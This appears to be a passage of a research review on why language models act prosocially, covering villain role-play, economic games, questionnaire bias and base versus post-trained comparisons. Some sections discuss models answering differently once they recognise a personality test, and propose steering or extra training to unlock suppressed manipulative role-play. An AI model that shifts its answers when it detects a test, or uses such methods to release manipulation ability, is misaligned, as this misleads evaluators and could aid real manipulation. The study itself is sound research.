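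This probably makes the judges look worse than they are. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions that were hard for another model, Qwen-max, and a judge in Moral RolePlay is already told who is speaking. Random mistakes by the judge would affect heroes and villains alike, so they could create a false gap only if the judge scored villains more harshly or less accurately. That's possible, because the judge has presumably had safety training too, and might mark a charming villain as out of character.

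Villains could also score lower partly because they speak less. The length bonus for four lines of dialogue is about as large as the 0.59-point gap between paragons and villains. Human judges could check both possibilities by scoring a sample of scenes from each level, all of equal length.

### Models told to be greedy

In the ultimatum game, selfishness can be measured by how much money a player tries to keep, so no one has to judge how convincing a performance is. If safety training stops models from acting selfishly, a model told to be greedy should still make fairly generous offers.

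In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) had six models divide $10 in 2,700 games. They told each player that it was greedy, fair or selfless, and described a greedy person as someone who "only cares about themselves". A responder could refuse an offer and wait for another, for up to five rounds. If the players hadn't agreed by then, both got nothing.

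The greedy proposers chose a greedy strategy for 896 of 899 opening offers, while the selfless ones chose a generous strategy for only 740 of 899. If a trained tendency to be kind were overriding the assigned roles, one would expect the greedy proposers to depart from their role more often than the selfless ones. The prompt partly explains the difference, because all proposers were instructed to maximise their own share, which suits a greedy character and conflicts with a selfless one.

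Yadav and colleagues nevertheless think that the models held back. They expected a greedy proposer to keep at least 70%, but greedy proposers ended up with 60 to 64% on average. They suggest that training for cooperation may be the cause, but acknowledge that they didn't test base models. The comparison is a little unfair, because 70% was their standard for the opening offer, while the 60 to 64% is what proposers kept after bargaining with someone who could refuse. The opening offers fell short by less. On average, greedy proposers missed their target by about 62 cents more than fair proposers missed theirs.

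Selfless proposers missed their target by almost as much in the other direction, keeping more than a selfless person should. Both kinds of player moved towards an even split. A lean towards kindness would instead have made the selfless players more generous.

In a smaller follow-up with newer models, greedy proposers seemed to do even worse. GPT-5.2 ended up with 47 to 48% when both players were greedy, and Claude Opus 4.8 with exactly half against both fair and greedy responders. These are final settlements. Both models' opening offers met the 70% standard every time, which suggests that the models did act greedily, contrary to Yadav and colleagues' interpretation.

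Claude's games against fair responders lasted all five rounds. Those responders refused offers averaging about $2.50, so Claude was asking for about three quarters of the money. It apparently kept this up until the last round, when another refusal would have left it with nothing, and then settled for half. Against selfless responders, it took about 90% straight away. A greedy person who also wanted to be paid might play much the same way.

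### Ruthless personalities

Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, used a single round, so nobody could bargain. Proposers could split €40 evenly or keep €32 of it. The study gave 17 open models a personality at one of five levels of the Dark Factor, a psychological measure of how far someone pursues their own gain at other people's expense. At the top level, the prompt described the model as ruthlessly pursuing its own interests and willing to harm or manipulate others.

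The personalities changed the models' offers a great deal, from 91% fair at the lowest level to 17% at the highest. In a study of people who had made the same choice, the share fell from 90% to 34%. The models readily followed the instruction to act ruthlessly. People who score high on a questionnaire have been given no such instruction, so the steeper fall doesn't mean that models are more selfish by nature. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, which Ferraz and colleagues tested separately, made only fair offers at the two lowest levels and no fair offers at the other three.

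The responders had to accept €8 of the €40 or refuse and leave both players with nothing. As their assigned personality became more selfish, they wrote less about fairness and cooperation and more about gain when explaining their choices, as expected, but their decisions changed much less. They accepted 69% of the time at the lowest level, 92% in the middle and 75% at the highest. Five of the 17 models accepted every offer at every level.

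Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the prompts changed the responders' language but not their motivation, and suggest that safety training may explain the drop at the highest levels. But it isn't clear that a selfish responder should behave any differently, since someone who cares only about money would take the €8. A refusal could also be in character at the highest level, because it costs the proposer €32 and the character is described as someone who may enjoy the suffering of others.

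Ferraz and colleagues describe the human results inconsistently, so the comparison with people doesn't settle what a selfish responder should do. They write in their introduction that people with darker personalities were more likely to accept unfair offers, but in their analysis they write that such people were less likely to accept them.

A further test suggests that the models had trouble interpreting the personality descriptions. For five of the models, Ferraz and colleagues rewrote the descriptions to spell out what each personality implied for the decision. They told a ruthless responder, for instance, that taking €8 is objectively better than taking nothing. The correlation between selfishness and acceptance rose from −0.29 to +0.46. As responders, the models could evidently act on a selfish personality once the prompt explained what it meant for the decision.

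These games are evidence against the broad claim that safety training keeps models from playing selfish parts. They are much weaker evidence about deceit, because a proposer can keep €32 without lying. The training may still interfere when a character has to manipulate someone.

### Unwilling or unable

A model that writes Maeve clumsily may lack the ability to do better, or something in its training may prevent it. If it lacks the ability, more capable models should write the part better without any change to their safety training. But if training is suppressing the ability, a different prompt or a little extra training might bring it out, including for people who want help with real manipulation.

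A model is "unwilling" here, whatever its motives, if it can manipulate convincingly under other conditions but fails to do so when the part is harmful. It is "unable" if no change of purpose, instruction or training, short of teaching it the skill, makes its manipulation convincing.

One good test would keep the deception the same and change its purpose. Suppose Mara has to lure Tom away from his desk for an hour without making him suspicious. In one version she does it so his colleagues can set up a surprise party, and in the other she does it so he misses his interview. The lies, the number of choices and Tom's suspicions can be the same in both. A model that succeeds in the party version but fails in the interview version has the skill and isn't using it, while a model that fails in both probably lacks the skill.

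Moral RolePlay offers weak evidence that models may be able to play manipulators whose intentions are good. Its six manipulative characters who are flawed but good had an average penalty of 3.06, about the same as most other characters at that level. But six characters are far too few to rely on, and they may have had easier scenes.

Another approach is to show a model two versions of a scene, such as the two with Maeve and Erawan, and ask which is truer to the characters. If the model can't tell, it probably isn't suppressing an ability to write the better version. A correct answer would prove less, because many readers can recognise a well-written villain but couldn't write one.

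Giving models advice can also help to separate the explanations. Researchers could write a guide to playing manipulators, like the strategy guide that helped GPT-5-mini play a werewolf in He and colleagues' tests. If a model played Maeve better with the guide, at least part of the problem would be a lack of know-how.

Researchers can also change the model itself. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that, after extra training on examples of an evil character, expressed malice strongly and consistently, even in reply to harmless prompts. Safety training evidently hadn't made them incapable of sounding evil. But the new examples may have taught them some of what they needed, and models could already produce open malice. Claude's Maeve, for example, was openly malicious but lacked charm and patience.

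Steering avoids the problem of new examples because it changes a model's internal activity while it runs. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) compares models playing the ultimatum game with a neutral prompt, with a fairness-minded personality in the prompt, or with steering. The same design could be used with a manipulative character such as Maeve. If weakening a model's tendency to avoid deceit made her more seductive, the model must already have been able to play her that way. If it only made her ruder, a lack of skill would be the better explanation.

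## The view that models reproduce what people approve of, not what people do

Models may also differ from people because they learn an overly favourable account of how people behave. On this view, books and websites contain more admirable conduct than daily life does, and the people who rate chatbots' answers during post-training favour polite, agreeable ones. A model trained on both would portray an idealised person, even in a harmless scene where nobody had asked it to be kind.

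Having an idealised picture of people is different from having a kind disposition or a block on harmful roles. Suppose a model has to estimate how many people who wanted Mara's promotion for themselves would still help Tom prepare for his interview. A model with an idealised picture of people would guess too high. A kind model could answer accurately, just as a generous person can know that many others are selfish. So could a model whose safety training keeps it from playing cruel characters, since making an estimate doesn't involve playing anyone. Forecasts, surveys and ordinary conversation should therefore provide the best evidence for or against this view.

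### Predicting what people did in games

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested how well 120 pairs of open models, each with a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer, predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. In the bargaining game, two players took turns proposing how to split a sum that lost value with each delay. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller haggled over a price. In each of the persuasion game's 20 rounds, a seller who knew whether a product was good sent the buyer a message about it, and the buyer decided whether to buy. The remaining decisions came from ten-round games of the prisoner's dilemma and of the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one.

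The model reads the rules and everything that has happened so far, up to the point where the player's decision comes next. Shapira and colleagues then look up the probability that the model gives to each decision word. If it gives 0.54 to "accept" and 0.36 to "reject", and spreads the other 0.10 over unrelated words, its predicted chance of acceptance is

0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.60

They do this for every decision and calculate the correlation between the predictions and what people did, counting acceptance as 1 and refusal as 0. Here is an invented example with four offers:

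| Offer | What the person did | Base model's prediction | Post-trained model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accepted (1) | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| B | Refused (0) | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| C | Refused (0) | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| D | Accepted (1) | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| **Correlation** | | **0.89** | **0** |

The post-trained model in this example expects everyone to accept and can't tell the good offers from the bad ones.

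In the real comparison, the base model had the higher correlation in 213 of 235 cases. The advantage reversed when there was no history for people to react to:

| Decisions predicted | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated games | 81 | 13 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Persuasion, first round only | 23 | 30 |
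| Negotiation, first round only | 33 | 39 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The 235 cases exclude pairs in which either model gave the decision words less than 80% of the probability or neither model's correlation reached 0.3. Without these filters, base models win 380 comparisons to 100, a smaller but still large advantage. The comparisons also aren't independent, because 32 of the 120 pairs are Qwen models. None of the models has more than 72 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the leading chatbots.

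The prompt format doesn't explain the difference. Base models usually receive plain text and post-trained models a chat format, but base models won about five times as often when both received the same format, whether plain text or chat.

Even the better predictions were fairly poor. In bargaining, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.45 with people's decisions, and the post-trained version had a correlation of −0.03. The figures for the 70B model were 0.39 and −0.27. The −0.27 does not fit the idealisation view well, because it means the post-trained 70B model tended to expect acceptance more strongly for the offers that people refused. Mere over-optimism about people would lead a model to expect too many of them to accept, but would not produce this reversal.

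### Why a "selfish" prompt doesn't help

When Shapira and colleagues also told both models in each pair to maximise personal gain, base models still won 100 comparisons to 6 in bargaining and negotiation, compared with 101 to 5 under the standard prompt. If the only problem with post-trained models were that they made players too generous, a selfish instruction might have corrected it.

But people in these games aren't consistently selfish. They refuse a stingy offer out of annoyance, soften after a friendly message, or stop trusting a seller who has cheated them twice. A model that assumes a selfish player instead of an idealised one still predicts behaviour from a simple rule.

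Correlation depends only on how predictions rise and fall from one decision to the next, so it wouldn't change if the selfish prompt lowered every prediction by 0.2. A model with predictions of 0.90, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.90 in the example above would get a perfect correlation of 1, even though it predicted that people would accept the offers they refused. The scores show that post-trained models are worse at telling which offers people will accept, but not that these models overestimate how nice people are.

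Another prompt told the models to predict what a participant had decided, and base models won 105 comparisons and lost 3. This is evidence against the idea that a block on playing harmful roles explains the gap, because predicting a decision doesn't require playing a role.

### Two meanings of "normative"

Shapira and colleagues call the post-trained models normative, meaning they describe how people should act. They argue that raters reward cooperative, fair and socially appropriate answers, so the models predict people better in situations where people follow those norms. In a first round, a player has nobody to punish or repay. After players have interacted for a while, they start to retaliate and hold grudges, and the post-trained models' predictions get worse.

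For the one-shot games, however, they compared the predictions with the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing alone. Post-trained models' predictions correlated with it at 0.41 on average, and base models' at 0.28. People's own choices correlated with it at 0.62, so predictions that leaned towards the equilibrium were more accurate.

The equilibrium is the textbook answer, but it isn't necessarily kind. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is for both players to defect. Post-trained models predicted people better in this type of one-shot game too, by 57 pairs to 14, and an overly favourable view of human nature is unlikely to explain that. Post-training seems to move models towards a standard answer, which can be either cooperative or calculating.

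The base models may also do better in later rounds for the simpler reason that they learn to continue a document in keeping with what came before, and the record of a long game contains a lot of information about one particular player. Post-training could weaken that skill without changing how the model expects people in general to behave. Shapira and colleagues correctly point out that a general loss of ability would have hurt the post-trained models everywhere, including in one-shot games, but this doesn't rule out a loss of that specific skill.

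Reading probabilities from single words may also put post-trained models at a disadvantage. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models predicted groups of people's answers to questions from 20 earlier studies. Post-trained models did much better when they stated percentages, such as 30% for one option and 70% for the other, than when the researchers used the probabilities the models gave to the answer letters. Shapira and colleagues' post-trained models might also have done better if they had stated percentages. But the method can't be the whole explanation, because the same models came out ahead on the one-shot games when tested the same way.

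### How ratings could narrow a model's answers

A standard formula describes what happens when developers train a model on ratings while keeping it close to its starting point:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(rating / β)

A smaller β lets the ratings change the model more. Suppose a base model gives a forgiving reply a probability of 40% and a retaliating reply 60%, and raters score the forgiving reply one point higher. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of forgiveness by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 83%. The probability of retaliation falls to 17%, although it was the more common response in the original text.

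This view would explain why post-trained models fail to predict grudges and reprisals. But it assumes that raters' preferences about how a chatbot answers users carry over to the model's predictions about strangers in a bargaining game.

Hu and colleagues' results fit the idea that post-training narrows models' answers. It improved predictions for questions on which most people agreed and worsened them for questions on which people were divided. But a model that puts too much weight on the most common answer would show this pattern whether or not that answer was admirable. Post-training also doesn't generally make models worse at predicting people, since among the larger models, post-trained versions did better overall than base models. Qwen2.5-72B scored 13.3 before post-training and 27.6 after it, on a scale where 100 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than treating all the options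 as equally likely.

### Polite chatrooms

In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) studied what models write when they play ordinary people with nothing to win. They put between two and eight copies of a model in a chatroom (up to 32 for Llama 3.1 8B), gave each copy a character and had them take turns discussing a topic. On each turn, a character could write two or three sentences or stay silent. The 4,400 conversations came from eight models by OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek.

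The models' messages were more positive than those in two collections of human chats, and contained fewer words of disagreement. The models also repeated themselves more and changed the subject less readily than people did. In one conversation, the word "park" came up in the first message, and the characters kept talking about picnics and relaxing in the park.

The reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were less positive than the others, and o3's tone didn't differ significantly from that of one of the human collections. SocialEval similarly found that the reasoning models R1 and o1 only slightly preferred positive lines but still did badly with antisocial goals.

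The human chats are a questionable standard for ordinary conversation because researchers collected them for other projects. Paid crowd workers talked to strangers online, either about articles they had just read or while playing an assigned character, so they had little reason to quarrel. Group chats among friends or colleagues are probably less polite, so the true gap is probably larger than the measured one.

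Other features of the comparison could exaggerate the gap. Bian and colleagues scored tone with a program that adds up the emotional words in a message. If the crowd workers wrote shorter messages than the models, they would tend to get lower scores for the same mild friendliness. The models were also talking to copies of themselves, so each cheerful message could prompt another. With Llama 3.1 8B, the tone became more positive as groups grew beyond five members. Some of the cheerfulness may therefore come from the group and be weak evidence of how the model imagines any one person.

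### Where the flattering picture might come from

For some of the conversations, the models invented the characters themselves. Bian and colleagues compared these characters' jobs with estimates of the world's workforce and with how often job titles appear in a large collection of digitised books:

| Type of job | World's workers | Job mentions in books | Characters invented by models |
|---|---|---|---|
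| Professionals | 10.4% | 52.2% | 26.6% to 62.2% |
| Managers | 3.5% | 13.6% | Up to 13.5% |
| Farm, forestry, fishing and elementary workers | 40.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% to 6.4% |

The models' characters resemble people in books much more than people in the world. This is good evidence that uneven coverage in text can carry over into simulations. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, since many of the world's farm workers would be unlikely to join an English-language chatroom.

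It's weaker evidence about moral conduct. A teacher isn't necessarily kinder than a farm labourer, and text doesn't always portray people as better than they are. Novels and news reports contain far more murders than most people come across. In the collection of novels that Yi and colleagues used, egoists were slightly more common than moral paragons. Writers seem to favour what is interesting or prestigious, which is only sometimes also good.

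Bian and colleagues studied the effect of ratings using two public collections of rated chatbot answers, PRISM and UltraFeedback. In both, answers that scored above the midpoint of the scale had a more positive tone than those below it, and the difference was larger in PRISM. Only PRISM shows directly what people prefer, because UltraFeedback's ratings come from an AI model. Even in PRISM, positive answers may have scored well for reasons other than tone, since a refusal or an apology for not knowing something sounds negative and is also less useful.

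Bian and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They didn't compare any model with its own base version, so their chatroom results can't separate the effects of training text from those of ratings. Shapira and colleagues' pairs of base and post-trained models can partly separate them. Both models in a pair have learned largely from the same text, so the differences between them should come mostly from post-training.

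### Social desirability bias in questionnaires

People often describe themselves as calmer, healthier and more considerate than they are, which psychologists call social desirability bias. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland et al., 2024) found something similar in models. The models took a 100-item personality test, either one question at a time in separate sessions or in batches. When GPT-4 answered 20 questions at once, its score for agreeableness rose from 3.64 to 4.41 out of 5 and its score for neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across the five traits, the average shift was 1.2 human standard deviations.

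GPT-4 could usually recognise a personality test from five questions. Telling it that it was taking a test had about the same effect as asking five questions together, even when it saw only a single question, which suggests that recognising the test affects its answers. When Salecha and colleagues reversed the wording of the questions, the shift in answers fell by about half, so part of it depended on phrasing.

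In the newest replication, *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, O'Malley (2026) had four OpenAI models from 2024 answer questionnaires about anxiety, depression, drinking and lifestyle as "a random member of the public". In 14 of 16 comparisons, models gave healthier answers when shown the whole questionnaire than when shown each question alone. GPT-4o's depression score, for example, fell from 13.5 to 7.3 out of 27. In one of the two exceptions, GPT-4o mini reported more drinking when shown the whole questionnaire.

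The actual scores are harder to reconcile with an idealised person. The average depression score in the general population is about 3, and GPT-4o's imaginary member of the public scored higher than that even after the shift. All four models still scored above average for both anxiety and depression. O'Malley warns against close comparisons with these averages because the models didn't know whom they were supposed to represent. Still, seeing the whole questionnaire moved the models' anxiety and depression scores towards the approved end, which brought them closer to people's scores.

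Models' scores on personality tests do look idealised. According to *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averages 4.27 out of 5 for agreeableness, compared with 3.66 for people, and 2.11 for neuroticism, compared with 3.04 for people. But it is uncertain what these scores measure. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers developed the tests for people and that it remains unclear whether they apply to models.

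Newer models can identify the answers people admire. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) had nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer as 50 invented people with assigned personalities. Each model answered once honestly and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the instructions to impress shifted every model's answers towards the admired end of all five personality traits. Most of the shifts disappeared when the models had to choose between two equally admired statements.

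The models were told to impress, so this doesn't show that they flatter people without being asked. When they answered honestly, their answers followed the assigned personalities fairly well, so they can evidently portray an anxious or disagreeable person if the prompt describes one. An idealised picture is more likely to matter when the prompt doesn't describe the person's character.

### Comparing models with real survey answers

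A direct test compares a model's answers with real people's answers to the same questions. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025) did this with 5,441 respondents to an American election survey. Three models answered as invented Americans with varied ages, races and political views. For nine of the questions, the researchers identified one answer as the most socially approved, such as wanting more government help with health insurance.

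All three models leaned towards the approved answers on average. The mean gap was 0.12 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale from −1 to 1. For a question whose answers have no natural order, a gap of 0.19 means the model gave the approved answer 19 percentage points more often than people did. The lean wasn't uniform, however, as Llama 3.1 70B gave answers supporting gay marriage less often than the real respondents did.

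On all nine questions, the approved answer was also the more left-wing one, so a left-wing lean could produce much of the same result. The questions that divided left and right least were about drug addiction and gender roles. GPT-4.1-mini leaned towards the approved answer on drug addiction and away from it on gender roles.

Chapala and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias. Assuring the models that nobody would judge their answers, a common technique with people, made GPT-4.1-mini's answers less realistic. Asking what "this respondent" would think, instead of asking directly, narrowed the gap for GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. These two models must have contained more information about real opinions than their direct answers showed, so part of the error came from how they answered rather than from an inaccurate picture of people.

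Models may also idealise the users they talk to. In *PACIFIC* (2026), a model tried to infer users' personalities from their stated preferences. It recognised every high trait score but only 0 to 40% of the low ones, which the paper attributes to social desirability bias. That bias would not explain missed low scores on neuroticism, where a low score is the flattering one. If the model missed those too, it may simply have tended to answer "high".

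### Predicting people and acting among them

A model can be bad at predicting people without being bad at dealing with them, as Shapira and colleagues point out. A player who always chose the equilibrium move would be a poor guide to human behaviour, since people often depart from it. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), the source of the human data for the repeated games, also reports how models played such games. The models did particularly well in games that reward self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and less well in the Battle of the Sexes, where players have to coordinate. Whether post-training makes models play more kindly is a separate question from whether it makes them worse at prediction.

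In SocialEval, the player has to choose Mara's lines and predict how Tom will respond to them. A model that overestimates how well people behave could expect the bullies in Ming Qin's story to back down, and it would then fail even if it were not reluctant to do harm.

However, Ming Qin isn't trying to hurt anyone. Stories of every kind contain unpleasant characters, so misjudging them would lower a model's scores in general. An idealised picture of people would explain why models do so badly at induction in particular only if it made manipulation look less effective than it is. It might, if the model imagines Tom as too confident to be put off by a sigh about long working hours. But an idealised Tom would also be trusting, so the model should expect him to believe whatever Mara tells him.

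## Whether post-training creates the prosocial lean

If training as an assistant gives models their prosocial lean, base models should lack it. If safety training is thenature of that cause, for instance, a base model should play a manipulative colleague about as well as a kind one, because nobody has trained it to refuse anything. If the pretraining text or poor planning causes the lean, base models should already have the same trouble with hostile goals.

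The best comparisons of base and post-trained models come from economic games, where post-training usually lowers cooperation. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that assistant training makes models kind, because several of the base models cooperate in a way that has little to do with kindness.

### Seven model families at three stages

In *M-CARE* (2026), Mistral 7B and its partner cooperated in every round of ten matches, while Llama 3.1 8B reached mutual cooperation in 52.8% of rounds. The models are about the same size, so size can't explain the difference. The paper notes that comparing base and post-trained versions of the same model would isolate the effect of training on human feedback.

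*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison with seven families of open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Each family has a base model, a version trained on demonstrations of good answers, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same version played each other for 200 rounds. The prompts gave a 99% chance of another round and told the models to aim for long-run points. Models could see either the last two rounds or the last forty.

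These are the average cooperation rates with forty rounds visible, at the payoffs most favourable to cooperation:

| Game | Cooperative action | Base | After demonstrations | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Contribute to a shared pot | 59.8% | 43.2% | 42.2% |
| Common resource | Take less than you could | 68.0% | 31.4% | 23.6% |
| Donation | Pay so that two others gain | 54.3% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
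| Volunteer's dilemma | Pay for something that everyone gets if anyone pays | 80.6% | 51.9% | 46.0% |
| Assurance | Join a project that succeeds only if enough others join | 87.2% | 80.8% | 85.2% |

A trust game gave the same overall result. The exception was the traveller's dilemma, where post-training made play more cooperative. In this game, two players each claim a sum of money. They earn the most together if both claim the maximum, but a player who claims slightly less than the other gets a bonus at the other's expense. On a scale from 0 (the lowest claim) to 100 (the highest), base models averaged 39.6 and the post-trained versions averaged 67.2 and 62.6.

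Most of the fall in the other games happens during training on demonstrations. Preference training, which people often blame for making chatbots too agreeable, changes the averages much less.

### Cooperation or indifference

Post-trained models responded more than base models to the cost of cooperating in the public goods game. At the most favourable payoff, each token in the pot returns 0.8 tokens to every player, so contributing a token costs the giver 0.2. At the least favourable payoff, the return is 0.4 and the cost triples to 0.6. This increase barely affected the base models, whose average contribution rate went from 59.8% to 57.2%. The rate fell from 43.2% to 33.7% after training on demonstrations and from 42.2% to 31.4% after training on preferences or rewards.

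The averages hide very different base models:

| Family | Base, return 0.8 | Base, return 0.4 | After demonstrations, return 0.8 | After preferences or rewards, return 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 40.7% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeekMath | 98.6% | 98.8% | 35.6% | 3.8% |
| Tülu 3 (from Llama 3.1) | 98.5% | 98.4% | 50.6% | 45.4% |
| Zephyr (from Mistral) | 47.9% | 47.9% | 56.8% | 90.6% |
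| InternLM2 | 36.9% | 37.9% | 46.4% | 54.4% |
| OLMo 3 | 20.3% | 4.8% | 8.5% | 16.1% |
| Nemotron (from Qwen3) | 16.8% | 12.8% | 63.9% | 50.7% |

Three base models contribute almost every time, and two contribute a little under half the time, however much they give up by doing so. A model can cooperate 100% of the time by always picking the first option, as Qwen may have done in Gao and Raffo's game, and one that picks at random would cooperate half the time.

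SmolLM2's base model is the clearest case. It cooperated more than 99% of the time in all five games in the first table, but in the traveller's dilemma it claimed almost the lowest sum allowed, about 4 out of 100. A cooperative player would have claimed a high sum, since high claims leave both players better off. Always choosing the first option would produce this pattern if the cooperative action came first in the five games and the lowest claim came first in the traveller's dilemma. An earlier study by some of the same researchers numbered the options in roughly this order, with the contribution first and the highest claim last. If CoopShift did the same, the base model's apparent cooperation may only reflect a tendency to choose the first option.

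OLMo's and Nemotron's base models are more informative because they behave differently in different games. They donate at most 2% of the time but nearly always join the assurance project, where joining benefits a player if the others join too. A self-interested player who understood the rules would act in roughly the same way. After post-training on demonstrations, Nemotron's public goods contributions rose from 17% to 64%, while OLMo's fell from 20% to 9%, though OLMo's fall may be noise because its base model varied so much between runs.

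Without the three families whose base models contribute almost every time, the average public goods contribution *rises* with training, from 30% to 44% and then 53%. This recalculation is also skewed, because it leaves out the biggest falls, which come from base models that start near 100% and can only go down. In the remaining four families, however, donations fall from 23% to 16%, and restraint with the common resource falls from 47% to 29%.

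DeepSeekMath is also a poor guide to assistant training, because its developers trained it to solve mathematics problems. Its drop from 98.6% to 3.8% may show how a model behaves once it starts calculating, but it is weak evidence of how training changes a model when raters reward politeness.

CoopShift gives good evidence that post-training makes small models respond more to payoffs, but weaker evidence that it makes them less kind, because it isn't clear that most of the base models were kind.

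### Why a longer record lowers cooperation

The amount of visible history also affects cooperation. With forty rounds visible instead of two, average cooperation over six games fell by 1.2 points for base models, 8.1 points for models trained on demonstrations and 10.9 points for models trained on preferences or rewards. Cooperation fell in the post-trained models of all seven families, and in six it fell more than in the base models. The decline was 6.9 points larger after training on demonstrations than in base models, but with only seven families this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 0.2 to 13.7.

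Some of this contrast has the same cause as before, since a base model that doesn't respond to the payoffs may not respond to the history either. But the pattern also appears in the two families whose base models respond to the game. With the longer record, OLMo's cooperation rose by 1.7 points before post-training and fell by 13.5 points after training on demonstrations. Nemotron's fell by 6.0 points before post-training, 10.9 after training on demonstrations and 19.7 after preference training.

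The earlier study, *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), helps explain the effect. Seven post-trained models played four games for up to 500 rounds and could see between 0 and 80 past rounds, depending on the condition. Cooperation declined as the visible record got longer in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it could see two past rounds and 20.6% when it could see 80.

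Suppose a player defects by chance in round 10. If players can see only the last two rounds, they no longer see that defection by round 13. If they can see the last forty, it stays in view through round 50, along with any retaliation that followed. Each retaliation adds another defection to the record, which makes further defection more likely.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of the record was responsible by replacing the real history with an invented one in which everyone had cooperated, while keeping the prompts the same length. Cooperation largely recovered. They also trained Mistral 7B on explanations that included reasoning about future rounds, which raised its cooperation by 15 to 79 points in the four games with an 80-round record. This may be evidence that forward-looking reasoning protects cooperation, as they suggest, but the model could simply have learned to cooperate,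 since 98% of the training explanations ended in a cooperative choice.

CoopShift includes a test that separates concern for the future from reaction to the past. In the last round of a public goods game, the record of earlier rounds shouldn't matter to a player who only wants to maximize their own score. Yet showing models the record lowered their contributions by an average of 16 points after training on demonstrations and 12 after training on preferences or rewards, although the second effect varied enormously between model families. The models seem to be either reacting to how others treated them or continuing the pattern they see.

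This makes it hard to say whether post-training raises or lowers cooperation in general. Nemotron's preference-trained version cooperated slightly more than its base model when it could see two rounds (58% against 54%, averaged over five games) and less when it could see forty (39% against 46%). The next stage of training rewarded the model for obeying explicit constraints on its answers, which has no obvious connection with kindness, yet cooperation with forty rounds visible rose from 39% to 53%. But the model also almost stopped responding to payoffs, so this rise doesn't look much like greater concern for others.

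### Two words that switch cooperation on

Payoffs and history don't fully explain CoopShift's results. Zephyr's preference-trained version contributed 84% of the time at the least favourable public goods payoff, but donated only 19% of the time at the most favourable donation payoff. Each point a player gave up helped others slightly more in the donation game, so the payoffs can't easily explain the gap, but the descriptions of the games might.

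In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) tested the prompt's wording by having four post-trained models play 50-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves. In the prompt, they named the game, told the model to maximise its own payoff and mentioned that the equilibrium is for both players to defect. When asked for a one-word answer, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round of every run. The much smaller Llama-3-8B cooperated about 2% of the time.

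They then disguised the game in steps:

| Version of the game | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named prisoner's dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No mention of the equilibrium | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| No name, neutral description | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Payoffs rescaled as well | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| "Circle" and "Square" replace "Cooperate" and "Defect" | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

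The larger models kept cooperating until the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect" were removed. In six other dilemmas with random payoffs and neutral labels, they cooperated 0% to 39% of the time. People might also respond to the word "cooperate", but relabelling the options would probably not reduce their cooperation from 100% to about half.

The words don't make the larger models cooperate unconditionally. When one of them played Llama-3-8B, which defects, both players were soon defecting. Reasoning step by step before answering also weakened the effect. Llama-3-70B then defected almost every time, and the two Qwen models moved, on average, most of the way towards defection.

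Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the trigger words suppress equilibrium play and that the models don't lack competence. Their own results cast doubt on the models' competence. Across 48 games with neutral labels, Qwen2.5-72B came close to an equilibrium in 42%, and Llama-3-70B in none. Without the trigger words, the models mostly played erratically.

The larger Claude models cooperated about 70% of the time in Affonso's games despite the neutral labels, so wording can't fully explain cooperation. Outside researchers can't check whether Claude's cooperation comes from post-training because Anthropic hasn't released base versions of the models.

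### The late surge inside the network

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each of which adjusts a long list of numbers. After the last layer, the model converts that list into probabilities for the next word. A technique called the logit lens applies the same conversion after every layer, which gives a rough estimate of which answer is most probable at each stage. The estimate is rough because the model only has to produce words from its last layer.

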